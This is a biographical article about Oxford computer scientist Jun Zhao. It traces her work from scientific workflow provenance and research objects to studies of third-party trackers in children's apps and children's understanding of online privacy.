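# Jun Zhao: from e-Science provenance research to child-centred AI at Oxford

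## Career in outline, and the doctoral work on data provenance at Manchester

Jun Zhao is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, where she leads the Oxford Child-Centred AI Design Lab. The lab studies how AI systems affect children and how designers could build them around children's needs. She came to this subject in mid-career, after spending about ten years on how to record where scientific data come from so that other scientists can check and reuse them.

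Her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, dblp's *Jun Zhao 0003*, gives four posts:

- until 2007: University of Manchester, School of Computer Science
- 2007 to 2013: University of Oxford, Department of Zoology
- 2013 to 2015: Lancaster University, School of Computing and Communications
- since 2015: University of Oxford, Department of Computer Science

Zhao's page on the Department of Computer Science website, *Jun Zhao*, gives her current titles as Oxford Martin Fellow, Official Fellow of Reuben College and Senior Researcher in the department. dblp uses numbers to distinguish more than twenty researchers named Jun Zhao, and lists her as "Jun Zhao 0003".

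The University of Oxford's *Jun Zhao*, a 2026 profile in a series on women in AI, describes her PhD and first decade of research as computational biology, in which she applied AI algorithms to help biologists make sense of large datasets. Her publications from those years mostly have a narrower focus on data provenance and ways to combine data that biologists keep in separate places. They are computer science papers, although the intended users were biologists.

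### Recording how a result came about

"e-Science" was the name of a British funding programme in the 2000s and of the kind of research it funded, in which scientists link databases, programs and computing power over networks. An experiment that runs entirely on such resources, rather than at a laboratory bench, is called "in silico".

Zhao, Goble and colleagues describe a typical case in *Semantically Linking and Browsing Provenance Logs for E-science* (2004). A biologist compares gene activity in people with and without a disease, using a chip that measures many genes at once. One of the genes that stands out is labelled 1020_s_at, a label from the chip's manufacturer, Affymetrix. Public databases use different labels, so a bioinformatician translates it into a public one, fetches the gene's DNA sequence, submits the sequence to BLAST (a program that searches a database for similar sequences)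 and looks up the results. Doing this by hand requires a lot of copying between tools. A workflow is a stored chain of these steps that automatically passes the output of each step to the next.

Suppose the workflow returns a list of similar proteins. The provenance of that list is the record of how it was produced: BLAST version 3.1 searched version 41 of the protein database SWISS-PROT, at a certain time, using the sequence behind 1020_s_at. Public databases change constantly, so the same workflow may give a different list next month, and without the record nobody can tell whether a new database, a new setting or a mistake explains the change. *Provenance of e-Science Experiments*, an early paper by Greenwood, Goble and colleagues, including Zhao, compares provenance to the logbook that every bench scientist keeps. It divides provenance into the derivation path, which is the steps that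 led from input to result, and annotations, which are notes about an item such as who owns it or what it is biologically.

Zhao's group came to write these records in RDF, the Resource Description Framework, a standard for data on the web. RDF breaks every fact into a subject, a relation and an object, as in "This BLAST report was derived from that sequence." The names in these statements are web-style addresses, and if two files use the same address for the same sequence, their statements join into a single graph. Separate datasets published on the web in this form, so that others can connect them, are called linked data. At Manchester, getting different files to use the same address turned out to be the hard part.

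### myGrid, Taverna and the problem of the thesis

Zhao did her doctoral work inside myGrid, a pilot project of the e-Science programme that built software for bioinformaticians. Its main product was Taverna, a workbench in which scientists assemble existing services into workflows and run them. By 2006 Taverna gave access to more than 3,000 services, and scientists had used its workflows to identify a mutation associated with Graves' disease, an autoimmune disorder, and to build the first complete and accurate map of the stretch of chromosome 7 involved in Williams-Beuren syndrome. Her closest collaborators were Carole Goble and Robert Stevens, both at Manchester. Every publication that dblp lists for her up to 2007 carries both their names.

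Zhao received her doctorate for her 2007 thesis, *A conceptual model for e-science provenance*. The papers around it show that collecting provenance was fairly easy, because the workflow engine could log each run with no effort from the scientist, but that using a large number of logs was harder. A biologist might want to know which past experiments concerned Graves' disease, or which investigated T-lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell. One log in the 2004 paper, from June 2003, records the user's name, the start and end times (eight seconds apart), the service called, and an input named "probeSetId" of type "string" with the value 1020_s_at. It doesn't contain the word "lymphocyte", so a keyword search for that word would miss it.

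In the 2004 papers, Zhao and colleagues addressed this by attaching concepts to the logs. Each workflow already had a companion file that described its inputs and outputs in terms from an ontology, a formal hierarchy of concepts. That file identified the input "probeSetId" as an "Affymetrix probe set id". The engine did not pass this information to the log, so after the run they used a program that matched the name "probeSetId" in the two files and copied the concept across. Zhao, Goble and Stevens (2004), in *Semantic Web Applications to E-Science in silico Experiments*, call this "deep annotation" and contrast it with two alternatives. Annotation by hand was slow and prone to error. Matching the words on a page against a list of terms was quick, but it handled complex terms poorly and easily produced redundant links.

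Once the logs were labelled with concepts, the group could link related logs so that readers could browse between them. They used COHSE, a system by their Manchester colleague Sean Bechhofer that adds links to a web page based on the concepts in it. For example, two runs on different genes shared no data values, but both used an Affymetrix probe set id, so COHSE linked their logs. COHSE also used an automated reasoner. Because a probe set id is a kind of gene id, a reader could move up to the broader concept and find every run that had used any kind of gene id. Switching to another ontology gave the same pages different links. This reasoning is probably the closest the Manchester papers come to the "AI algorithms" of the Oxford profile, in the older, logic-based sense of AI.

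The paper demonstrates the links on example logs but reports no trial of whether biologists found things faster, so it establishes little more than that the method is feasible. The main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, was that the automatic step could supply the type of a data item but not its biological meaning. For example, it could label 1020_s_at as a probe set id, but not as something to do with lymphocytes. The biological labels were the ones some users cared about, and an expert still had to add them by hand. The ontology had been built for finding services, and the paper describes it as "poor" for linking logs.

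The early logs were documents in XML, a general format for structured text, and a second group of co-authors helped with the move to RDF. In *Using semantic web technologies for representing e-science provenance*, Zhao, Wroe and colleagues (2004) argued that the provenance of a single result connects very different things, including people, services, data and notes, and they explored RDF as a way to represent those connections. They identified the items with Life Science Identifiers, a naming scheme that biologists had proposed for worldwide use. Because complex RDF graphs are difficult to present to a reader, they displayed them in Haystack, an RDF browser that can show the same records from several points of view.

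### One sequence, several names

In *An Identity Crisis in the Life Sciences* (2006), Zhao, Goble and Stevens explained why recording provenance in RDF had not made it simple to combine the records of many runs. They write $P(r)$ for the provenance graph of a run $r$, and $P(d, r)$ for the part that concerns a data item $d$. If $d$ appears in two runs, a scientist may want to merge its two histories, $P(d, r_1) \cup P(d, r_2)$, or find what differs between them, $P(d, r_1) - P(d, r_2)$. Bioinformaticians routinely do this because they rerun workflows as databases grow or to try out settings. Both operations need $d$ to have the same name in both graphs, but its name usually differed between runs.

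Some of the extra names came from outside Taverna. The same DNA sequence is gi:15145617 in the American database GenBank and ac073846 in its European counterpart, EMBL-Bank, and a laboratory that keeps a local copy of either may add its own name. Taverna created the rest. The paper's example is a three-step workflow in which BLAST finds similar sequences, a second service extracts them from the BLAST report, and a third fetches the GenBank entry for each. The BLAST report is plain text with the GenBank identifiers embedded in it. When the second service extracts a sequence, Taverna registers a new object and gives it a new identifier, although the sequence already had one. This happens again on every run, so after ten runs one sequence may have ten Taverna names in addition to its public ones.

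The authors had two reasons for rejecting the obvious remedy of giving each item one permanent name. First, it would mix the histories of different runs. If $d$ came from item A in the first run and item B in the second, the merged graph would show that $d$ came from both, and it would be difficult to recover which run used which. Second, it would add computation, since Taverna would have to compare every new item with every old one while the workflow was still running.

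So they left the names alone and added a layer above them. For each item $d$ a separate service keeps a set, $IDSet(d) = \{id_1, id_2, \ldots, id_n\}$, of all the names that $d$ has received, and the set has an identifier of its own. There are three ways to decide whether a new item belongs to an existing set:

- If the item came from an outside database, the service looks for its outside identifier.
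- If the workflow computed the item, the service compares its value.
- If the item is a list, the service checks for a list of the same length whose members are all equal.

To compare two runs, a program replaces each name in both graphs with the identifier of its set and then looks for differences.

The authors built a prototype as a plug-in to Taverna and used it to find the similarities and differences between pairs of runs of the three-step workflow. They say this is much faster than searching for equal items during the comparison, but give no timings. The method deliberately leaves out half of the problem, the disagreement between outside databases, so a sequence that one run took from GenBank and another from EMBL-Bank would still count as two. Matching nested lists took a lot of computation, and large graphs needed a faster procedure. The authors left comparing runs of two different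 workflows with the same purpose for later work.

### A query from the First Provenance Challenge

Other groups were building provenance systems at the same time. About fifty researchers met in Chicago in May 2006 and decided to compare the systems by giving each one the same task. In *The First Provenance Challenge*, Moreau, Ludäscher and colleagues describe the exercise as informative rather than competitive. Sixteen teams took part, including myGrid.

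The task, as the organisers' page Provenance Challenge defines it, was a workflow that makes an average picture of the human brain. It starts from four brain scans, each with a header file of technical details, and one reference scan. Fifteen steps follow, in five stages:

1. align_warp compares each of the four scans with the reference and works out how to reshape it (four steps).
2. reslice applies the reshaping (four steps).
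3. softmean averages the four reshaped scans into one (one step).
4. slicer cuts the average through its centre along each of three axes (three steps).
5. convert turns each slice into an ordinary image file, an "Atlas Graphic" (three steps).

Teams could run the real programs or substitute dummies, because the test concerned the records rather than the brain analysis. They then had to answer nine queries from their records. The fifth was to find all Atlas Graphic images from workflows in which at least one input header contained the entry "global maximum=4095".

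Zhao, Goble and Turi wrote the myGrid entry in *Provenance Challenge Template*. They began with the headers. They queried the RDF records of one run for data items with the annotation 4095 and found one, whose identifier ends in DODN10.

The team next had to trace that header to the final images. Taverna stored only direct derivations, so no statement linked a header to an Atlas Graphic. The team wrote a procedure for such cases and called it "deep provenance". It finds the items derived directly from the header, then the items derived directly from those, and so on until it reaches items of the kind sought. Starting from DODN10, it went through the reshaping parameters, the resliced image, the averaged brain and the slices, and in the fifth round it reached three Atlas Graphics, DODN31, DODN32 and DODN33. Three is the correct number because the workflow's softmean step mixes all four scans,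 so each header contributes to all three final images.

Zhao and colleagues reported a result for each of the nine queries, though some results relied on more help than the wording of the query suggests. The fifth worked because the value 4095 was already attached to the header as an annotation, so the query did not look inside the header file. It also covered only one run, while the question was about all workflows, though Zhao and colleagues say it is easy to extend. Another query asked for steps that ran on a Monday, but the printed version selects runs that started after a given date and does not test for the day of the week. The ninth asked for images annotated "speech", "visual" or "audio", but the printed query covers only "speech". Because the team had used placeholder values for the intermediate data, a user who followed the trail to a resliced scan would have found no scan there.

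The seventh query raised the identity problem again. In it, a user runs the workflow twice, replacing one conversion program with two in the second run, and asks for the differences. Every item in the second run had a new identifier, so a direct comparison would have shown everything as changed. The team first normalised the identifiers, as in the identity paper, and then found only six items that differed: the three intermediate files and three final images that the new programs had made.

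They also criticised the challenge because its workflow had three or four copies of each step drawn out by hand, whereas a real workflow might put thousands of inputs through the same service. They proposed a version with loops and nested workflows.

Moreau and colleagues report that most teams in the challenge could tackle all the queries, but that it was unclear whether their answers were the same or equivalent. They also list the ambiguity of some queries among the lessons of the exercise. The researchers planned a second challenge to deal with some of these problems. The myGrid team published its full account in *Mining Taverna's semantic web of provenance* (Zhao, Goble and colleagues, 2008). By then the design combined Taverna's own logs with provenance from outside data providers, and a separate component, ProQA, handled the queries, including gathering records across runs. Zhao had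 already left Manchester for Oxford's Department of Zoology when the article appeared in April 2008.

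## Linked data and research objects at Oxford Zoology and Lancaster, 2007 to 2015

Zhao joined the Image Bioinformatics Research Group in Oxford's Department of Zoology, where she worked with David Shotton, Graham Klyne and Alistair Miles. In its work on fruit flies, the group had to deal with outside databases that used different names for the same thing, a problem her Manchester paper on identity had left aside.

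### One search across the fruit fly databases

Data on where genes are active in the body of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* were spread over several collections. FlyAtlas had microarray measurements of gene activity in different tissues. The Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project (BDGP) had images from in situ hybridisation, a staining method that shows where in a tissue a gene's RNA is present. Zhao's group had built a third collection, of in situ images of the testis. She was first author of the paper about it, *FlyTED* (2010), which reports 2,762 images covering 817 genes in normal flies and in seven mutant strains that do not form sperm properly.

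In *OpenFlyData*, Miles, Zhao and colleagues (2010) made the three searchable together. They thought existing ways of integrating data required too much investment, both at the start and later. Semantic web standards such as RDF might require less, but little was known about the costs and risks of using them, so the team built a working example.

According to *OpenFlyData.org*, an entry in SciCrunch's directory of research resources, users could search by a single gene, a batch of genes or a pattern of activity across tissues. Other programs could query OpenFlyData directly in SPARQL, the query language for RDF. OpenFlyData made joint searches possible by using data from FlyBase, a reference database on fly genes, to find other names for the gene a user typed and to distinguish genes that could be confused by name. A biologist could then see the FlyAtlas measurements for a gene next to the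 images from the other two sources.

At Manchester, Zhao's software had to determine which names belonged together. For OpenFlyData, FlyBase had already done most of this matching, so the method probably transfers best to fields that maintain a similar reference. OpenFlyData was a proof of concept, and the registry Database Commons now lists it as inaccessible. Zhao's next project was about this kind of loss.

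### Why workflows stop working

Wf4Ever was an EU-funded project on preserving workflows. Computer scientists at Oxford, Manchester and elsewhere worked on it with geneticists in Leiden and astronomers in Andalusia. Much of their material came from myExperiment, a website where scientists share workflows. In February 2012 the site had about 5,000 registered users and 2,200 workflows from some 21 systems, according to *myExperiment 2.0* (Soiland-Reyes, 2012).

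Publishing a workflow does not guarantee that it will still run. Zhao, Gomez-Perez and colleagues (2012), in *Why workflows break*, took a collection of Taverna workflows from myExperiment and looked for the root causes of what they call decay, the loss over time of the ability to run a workflow again or get the same results from it. The sample had 92 workflows, from the years 2007 to 2012. Belhajjame, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Using a suite of ontologies for preserving workflow-centric research objects*, summarise the four causes:

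- **Outside resources that change or disappear.** KEGG, a database of the chemical pathways in cells, replaced one kind of web service with another, and a large number of workflows on myExperiment that called the old one stopped working.
- **Missing example data.** A user might understand what a workflow was for and still not know what to feed into it.
- **A missing execution environment.** Some workflows needed other software on the user's own machine, such as the statistics package R.
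- **Insufficient documentation.** Without descriptions of the inputs, steps and outputs, a user could not tell what the analysis did.

Outside resources accounted for half of the decay. Missing example data stopped 15% of the sample, or about 14 workflows.

Accounts of the overall failure rate differ slightly, but all put it at 75% or more. In slides on the study, the researchers reported that 75% of the 92 workflows failed, and 91% of those from 2007 to 2009. Belhajjame and colleagues write "nearly 80%", and *Provenance and data differencing for workflow reproducibility analysis* (2014) gives "more than 80%" of about 100. The definitions of failure vary too. One account includes workflows that nobody could understand, and another includes those that ran but gave unexpected results. In a sample of 92, the gap between 75% and 80% is four or five workflows, so a few borderline cases could explain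 the difference.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this sample, which was about 4% of what myExperiment held. Zhao and colleagues expected it to apply to other workflow systems if their workflows also depended heavily on outside services. That condition seems fair. Most Taverna workflows combined web services with local scripts, but *The Taverna workflow suite* mentions some that ran entirely on local services, for example because clinical or commercial data had to stay behind a firewall. Such a workflow can't break when an outside service disappears, and its owners would have had less reason to put it on a public website. It can still fail because it lacks documentation, example data or the right software, but the study doesn't estimate how often this happens.

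Later tests of other systems also found many failures. Grayson, Marinov and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Reproduction of Workflows in the Snakemake Workflow Catalog and nf-core Registries*, ran workflows from two newer collections. These workflows package the software for each step in a container, which should solve much of the environment problem. Only 51% of the nf-core workflows and 11% of those in the Snakemake catalogue finished without crashing, and the test did not check whether the results were correct. Many of the Snakemake failures were due to missing example data, one of the four causes from 2012. Some of those workflows might have run for a person, since the automated test had to guess the command that starts them. In Galaxy, another widely used system, *Reusability Challenges of Scientific Workflows* (2023) found that 39% of workflows needed tool updates before they could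 be reused. The three studies used different tests, so their percentages do not show whether matters have improved since 2012.

### What goes into a research object

Zhao and colleagues recommended that scientists store a minimum set of supporting material with each workflow, and they provided a tool for packaging this material and checking that nothing was missing. The package is a research object, an idea that Sean Bechhofer, Carole Goble and others had proposed in 2010. It consists of an aggregation, which lists the files, and annotations written in RDF, which give each file's role, such as holding the hypothesis or being the input to a certain workflow.

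Hettne, Dharuri and colleagues (2013), in *Structuring research methods and data with the research object model*, built a research object for a real genetics experiment. Zhao was one of six authors who designed the semantic models for it. The experiment started from a genome-wide association study, which compares many people's DNA to find single-letter variants associated with a trait, in this case the levels of various chemicals in the blood. Such a study does not show what the variants do. The team therefore took the gene closest to each variant and looked up its function with two workflows. One searched KEGG, and the other used associations that text-mining software had drawn from the biomedical literature. A third workflow listed what else the text-mining database could match against.

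The table shows what the team put into the research object, and whether its checklist treated each item as essential ("must") or desirable ("should").

| Item | In the genetics experiment | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis or research question | Pathway data and text mining can together suggest what the variants do | Should |
| Sketch | A diagram of the two routes, KEGG and text mining | Should |
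| Workflows | Three Taverna workflows | Must |
| Web services of the workflow | Descriptions of the steps that call them | Must |
| Example input | A list of variants from the published study | Must |
| Provenance of the runs | 2,090 intermediate values, with a trace of how the runs produced them | Must |
| Results | A table of findings for 15 variants | Must |
| Conclusions | A text file that interprets the results | Must |

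The team first created an empty research object in a test version of myExperiment, which gave it a permanent web address. They then uploaded the files one at a time and chose a type for each, such as "Sketch" or "Workflow run". When they uploaded a workflow, myExperiment automatically extracted its structure and wrote it in RDF. Taverna exported the provenance, also in RDF. Finally, the team manually linked the input file to the workflows that used it.

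A program checks these RDF statements against the checklist. For each row of the table, it queries the research object for an item of that type and reports a missing "must" as more serious than a missing "should". Zhao, Klyne, Matthew Gamble and Goble had described the approach in a 2013 workshop paper. A publisher or researchers in another field can write a different list. A list can also require that an outside service responds, so a regular check could detect decay soon after it begins.

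The genetics object passed the checklist, but this is weak evidence for the method because the same team wrote the checklist and filled the object. The checklist also tests only whether items are present, not their quality, so a text file labelled "Hypothesis" meets that requirement whatever it contains. The queries better demonstrate the benefit. With one SPARQL query, the team retrieved the conclusions together with the workflows and input data behind them, which a reader of an ordinary article would have to piece together.

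KEGG supplied a function for 10 of the 15 variants, and text mining supplied one for all 15. All of the KEGG results and most of the text-mining results agreed with the published study. One text-mining result was new, connecting the variant rs7156144 with the production of tumour necrosis factor, a protein involved in inflammation. Hettne and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and did not test it in a laboratory.

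They acknowledge the package's limits. Nobody had repeated the analysis on independently collected data, so it fell short of full replication. The provenance trace recorded which service received which data but not what the steps meant biologically, and Zhao's Manchester logs had the same weakness. Some workflows produce too much data to bundle, so their research objects store only web addresses for the data and again depend on other people's servers.

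A package can make the loss of an outside service less damaging, though it cannot keep the service running. Belhajjame and colleagues explain how provenance helps with each of the four causes. If a service has gone, a scientist can resume from the point of failure using the intermediate results of an earlier run. The old inputs serve as example data, the trace of steps partly makes up for poor documentation, and a record of the operating system and software versions helps rebuild the environment. They add that a well-documented workflow is still worth having, because traces can be so complex that people struggle to find the relevant part.

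The research object model spread to some other fields, and Hettne and colleagues mention uses in musicology and astronomy. Taverna's developers voted to retire it in 2020 after work on it had stopped, according to *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2020).

### Lancaster and the FAIR principles

The genetics paper dates from Zhao's move to Lancaster in 2013, and lists her affiliation as Oxford Zoology but gives a Lancaster email address. She continued the Wf4Ever work at Lancaster. The 2015 article with Khalid Belhajjame, on which she is second author, describes all four RDF vocabularies: one each for the package, the steps of a workflow, the record of a run, and changes to a research object over time. The last follows directly from the decay study, because a scientist who replaces a service that has stopped working needs to record what the workflow looked like before.

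Its worked example is a study of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. The Leiden team took genes whose activity in three brain regions differs in patients, and checked which overlap with parts of the genome where chemical changes can switch genes on or off. They then used text mining to rank the overlapping genes by their connection to the gene that causes the disease.

*The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known publication from this line of work that Zhao co-authored. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Roughly, data should have a lasting identifier and a searchable description, and people should be able to retrieve the data or at least learn the conditions for access. The format should let others combine the data with other data, and the licence and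 provenance should be clear enough for reuse. Confidential data can meet much of this if their owner publishes a good description and the rules for access.

The FAIR principles grew out of a 2014 workshop in Leiden, and a working group later refined them. They stress that software, as well as people, should be able to find and use data without help. They do not require RDF or any other particular technology. Wilkinson and colleagues also apply them to workflows, citing the 2010 proposal for research objects. Many international organisations and countries have since endorsed the principles, according to *Crosswalks among stewardship maturity assessment approaches promoting trustworthy FAIR data and repositories*.

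Zhao is 52nd of the 53 authors. Apart from the first two names and the last, the order is almost alphabetical, so her position doesn't show how much she contributed. The list also includes five of her co-authors on the genetics paper, among them Goble and Marco Roos, the Leiden researcher who conceived that study. By the time the article appeared in March 2016, Zhao had moved to Oxford's Department of Computer Science.

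## App tracking and children's privacy: the work with Nigel Shadbolt and Max Van Kleek

After a decade of recording where scientific data came from, Zhao became a postdoctoral researcher in the Department of Computer Science on SOCIAM, a project on "social machines", meaning systems such as Wikipedia in which people and software do a job together. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded the project at Oxford, Southampton and Edinburgh. On its web page *Dr. Jun Zhao*, she described her aim as understanding how personal information moves between devices and the organisations behind them, and building technology that gives users more control over it.

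Her main collaborators belonged to the department's Human Centred Computing group, which studies how people use digital systems and how those systems affect them. Nigel Shadbolt, who led SOCIAM, is a professor of computer science and co-founded the Open Data Institute with Tim Berners-Lee. Max Van Kleek works on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Reuben Binns combines computing with data protection law in his research.

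The order of names on their papers gives a rough idea of who did what. Binns was first author of the two 2018 papers that counted trackers. Van Kleek was first author of *Better the devil you know* (2017), about showing users where their apps send data. Shadbolt usually comes last, where computer scientists often list the senior researcher. Zhao was fourth of six on the larger tracking paper and became first author when the work turned to children.

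### How a tracker works and how to find one

Most apps contain code that their makers did not write. A developer who wants to show adverts or count users adds a ready-made library from a company such as Google or Facebook, and the library sends data about the user to that company. Researchers call this code a third-party tracker because the company behind it is separate from the app's maker, the "first party".

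A single app reveals fairly little about a person, but one company may have code in thousands of apps and can link what the person does in all of them. It might combine a search in a hotel booking app with that person's behaviour in other apps to infer their shopping habits, social class or likely political opinions. Companies use such profiles mainly to target adverts, but also for credit scoring and political campaigns.

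In 2018 phone users could do little about this. Web browsers had tracker blockers, but neither Android nor Apple's iOS let people block trackers inside apps. Users could refuse an app access to their location, for example, but that setting applied equally to the app's maker and to the other companies with code in the app.

Researchers can look for trackers by running an app and watching its network traffic (dynamic analysis) or by searching its code without running it (static analysis). Dynamic analysis shows what the app actually sends, but researchers have to run every app separately, and they miss anything it doesn't do during the test. Static analysis is much faster. In *Third Party Tracking in the Mobile Ecosystem*, Binns, Lyngs and colleagues (2018) chose it so they could cover close to a million apps. The largest earlier app study they knew of covered 14,599.

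Their software worked in five steps:

1. It entered every string of up to five characters into the search box of Google's Play Store, collected the suggested search terms and used them to find apps.
2. It downloaded the apps and unpacked each one to get at the compiled code.
3. It searched the code for the names of internet hosts, the computers an app might contact, and shortened each name to its main domain.
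4. It compared these domains with a list of known trackers.
5. It looked up who owned each tracker. Flurry, for instance, belonged to Yahoo, which belonged to Oath, which belonged to Verizon.

The team made the tracker list by combining one from Web X-Ray, a project by co-author Timothy Libert, with one from the Oxford team's earlier work, including *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018). In that paper, Binns, Zhao, Van Kleek and Shadbolt compared 5,000 apps with 5,000 websites and found that some companies dominated both, although the leading trackers only partly overlapped.

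### What the team counted in 2017 and 2020

The main study covered 959,426 apps from the American and British stores, and 90.4% of them contained at least one tracker host. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had hosts in 88% of apps, Facebook in 43% and Twitter in 34%.

Children's apps were among those with the most trackers. Of the apps studied, 8,930 were in Google's Family categories, and their median was hosts from seven tracking companies, against five for all apps. Only news apps had as high a median. Of the Family apps, 28% had hosts from more than ten companies. Apps in the Education category, some of which are also for children, had a median of five.

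A host name in an app's code does not prove that the app ever contacts the host, and static analysis cannot show what data it would send. The list of trackers was also broad. It included Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, which many developers use simply to keep an app running, so the 90% is best read as the share of apps that *could* send data to a company that tracks people. Hosts belonging to DoubleClick, Google's advertising service, were in 61% of apps, which is a narrower and probably more telling figure. But the list left out many small trackers, so some counts will be too low.

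The team presented the paper in the last week of May 2018, days after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came into force. According to Binns and colleagues, a company that relies on consent to process the data of a child under 13 must, under the GDPR, get that consent from a parent. The EU's advisory body on data protection had also told companies not to profile children for marketing. Tracking was therefore heaviest in some of the apps where regulators most wanted to limit it.

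Many people expected the GDPR to reduce tracking, partly because it allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. In *Before and after GDPR* (2021), Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, again including Zhao, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, tested this by comparing about a million apps collected from the British store in early 2020 with those from 2017. They drew up a new list of trackers and recounted the 2017 apps with it, so only the last two columns of the table are comparable.

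| | 2017 apps, Binns and colleagues | 2017 apps, recounted by Kollnig and colleagues | 2020 apps, Kollnig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 959,426 | 958,270 | 1,000,750 |
| At least one tracker host | 90.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Median number of tracker hosts | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Median number of companies | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| More than ten companies | 17.4% | 15.3% | 15.8% |
| Median number of companies, Family apps | 7 | 6 | 5 |

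Very little had changed, apart from a small improvement in children's apps. Kollnig and colleagues also checked whether the market had become more concentrated, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

$$HHI = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the market share of company $i$, based on how many apps contained its trackers. A monopoly scores 1, and a hundred companies of equal size score 0.01. The index rose from 0.112 to 0.115, slightly above the 0.1 at which EU regulators start to see a market as potentially concentrated. When the researchers gave more weight to apps with more installs, it fell from 0.071 to 0.067.

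The researchers do not claim to have measured the effect of the GDPR, because other things also changed in those years. About a quarter of the 2020 apps had not been updated since the law came into force, which would hide part of any effect the law had on newer apps.

Other researchers still found problems in 2023. *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (2023), an Australian-funded study, reports abuse of advertising trackers and leaks of data without consent in children's apps. Another 2023 study found that 13 of 15 popular children's apps shared more with third parties than their privacy policies disclosed. All these numbers describe the apps available at the time, and the selection changes quickly. Only 34% of the 2017 apps were still in the Play Store in early 2020.

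### The turn to children

Zhao became a parent in 2015, which she gives as the reason her research changed. Around that time, she and her colleagues were studying data traffic from free apps in general. They found that even apps that taught toddlers the alphabet or counting were sending data to third parties, and her own children were among the users. In the Oxford profile, she says she was "outraged by what was happening to my children's data".

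This probably happened before the team had its figures for Family apps. They downloaded the apps for the large study in August and September 2017, and by that summer researchers on Zhao's next project were already talking to families. The EPSRC also funded this project, KOALA (Kids Online Anonymity & Lifelong Autonomy).

For *Are Children Well-Supported by Their Parents Concerning Online Privacy Risks* (2018), the KOALA researchers interviewed 12 Oxfordshire families and surveyed 250 parents online. Of the surveyed parents, 83% were very or somewhat happy with their child's awareness of privacy risks, and 78% expected the child to ask for help or click "no" if an app requested personal information it did not need. In the interviews, however, most children could not answer when asked what they thought about a favourite app requesting their camera, location or photos, and only 4 of 14 showed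 some ability to recognise the risks. The survey was not specifically of these children's parents, so the results do not directly test whether parents misjudge their own child.

### Bertie the koala

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) next studied what children aged 6 to 10 understand about online privacy. Researchers had paid this age group little attention, perhaps because adults often think these children are too young to grasp the subject. For *‘I make up a silly name’*, the team held 12 focus groups with 29 children between June and August 2018. They presented the results at CHI, the main conference in human-computer interaction.

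Each group had two to four children. To help them relax, everyone picked a soft toy and played a part, such as a teacher or parent. The researchers then showed the children story cards about Bertie, an eight-year-old koala who likes playing on a tablet, and asked them what Bertie should do and what they would do themselves.

In the first story, a video platform offers Bertie a new video after the one he has watched. Seven groups thought this was "autoplay", and only three said it might be linked to what he had watched before. Half the groups said Bertie should tell his parents, yet all but one said they would play the video and judge it for themselves.

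In the second story, a pop-up in a game asks for personal information, such as a name, an age or a recording of the child's voice. All but one group were suspicious, and the usual response was to close or delete the app or tell someone.

In the third, a free app sends Bertie's data to other companies without his knowledge. Ten groups wanted to involve parents, and all the children said they would stop using the app, even if it was a favourite.

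Zhao and colleagues analysed the answers using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flowing in ways that suit the context. They checked whether children could identify who was sending what to whom, and how. Children did well when someone openly asked for something private. The paper's title comes from this kind of case, and one ten-year-old girl said she made up a name online because she did not want people to know hers. Children did much worse when an app collected data without asking. Many then spoke of "hacking", a word they used for burglary, stolen accounts and Snapchat's tracking of their location.

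Experience could also mislead children. Two ten-year-old girls thought a game they talked to was safe because they had played it for a year or two and nothing bad had happened. Tracking rarely has consequences that a child would notice, so years of use without trouble are weak evidence that an app isn't tracking them.

The answers to the third story are probably the least reliable guide to behaviour. The card stated that data was leaving the tablet, which real apps seldom disclose so plainly. In the first story, where nobody pointed out the risk, almost every group would have carried on. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the families lived around an affluent area near a university and had chosen to take part, and that a teacher or assistant often sat in on the school sessions. The children may therefore have known more than average, or been more careful about what they said. The sample was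 too small to compare ages, with eleven ten-year-olds but only one seven-year-old.

### Why developers keep the trackers

For *Money makes the world go around* (2021), Ekambaranathan, Zhao and Van Kleek investigated why developers don't remove the trackers that children fail to notice. In the second half of 2019, they emailed 11,000 developers of family, educational and parental control apps on Google Play, received 134 survey responses and interviewed 20 developers.

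In the survey, 85% of developers thought it unethical to use targeted adverts with third-party trackers in children's apps. One developer had turned down about ten companies, each offering $100 to $400 a month to add its tracking library.

Almost all respondents (95%) said they did not share data with third parties, but 63% used third-party libraries, and 59% used Google Analytics, which sends data about users to Google. Many apparently did not count what a library sends as sharing. Interviewees often said they couldn't tell what libraries did in the background. One small team had believed it collected no data, then discovered that Unity, its game-building software, took personal data whenever someone made a purchase. Because they had so little information, developers tended to choose libraries from well-known companies, especially Google.

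The other reason was money. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees said that apps without adverts did not earn enough, and one had made about 40 euros in a year from a paid version. Another said that users in Russia gave his games one star because they had to pay instead of watching adverts, which lowered their ratings and hurt sales in other countries. Competitors also copied paid games and released them free, full of adverts. Fourteen interviewees had come to accept advertising as unavoidable. Advertising was less dominant in the survey, where 33% of respondents earned money from adverts and 25% from paid downloads.

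The researchers compared five sets of rules and guidelines for children's data, from the British data protection regulator, American law, UNICEF, Apple and Google. Under the British code, developers should switch profiling off by default and share children's data only for a compelling reason. The code does not list which libraries meet that standard, which is the information developers needed. Eleven interviewees struggled to find suitable guidance, and many relied on Google's rules, which they had to follow anyway to publish an app. Those rules ban personalised adverts for children but include no clear policy on sharing data with third parties.

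Ekambaranathan and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators publish a list of approved libraries. They are less hopeful about paid apps, because other studies had found trackers in those too and charging for privacy would exclude families who can't afford it.

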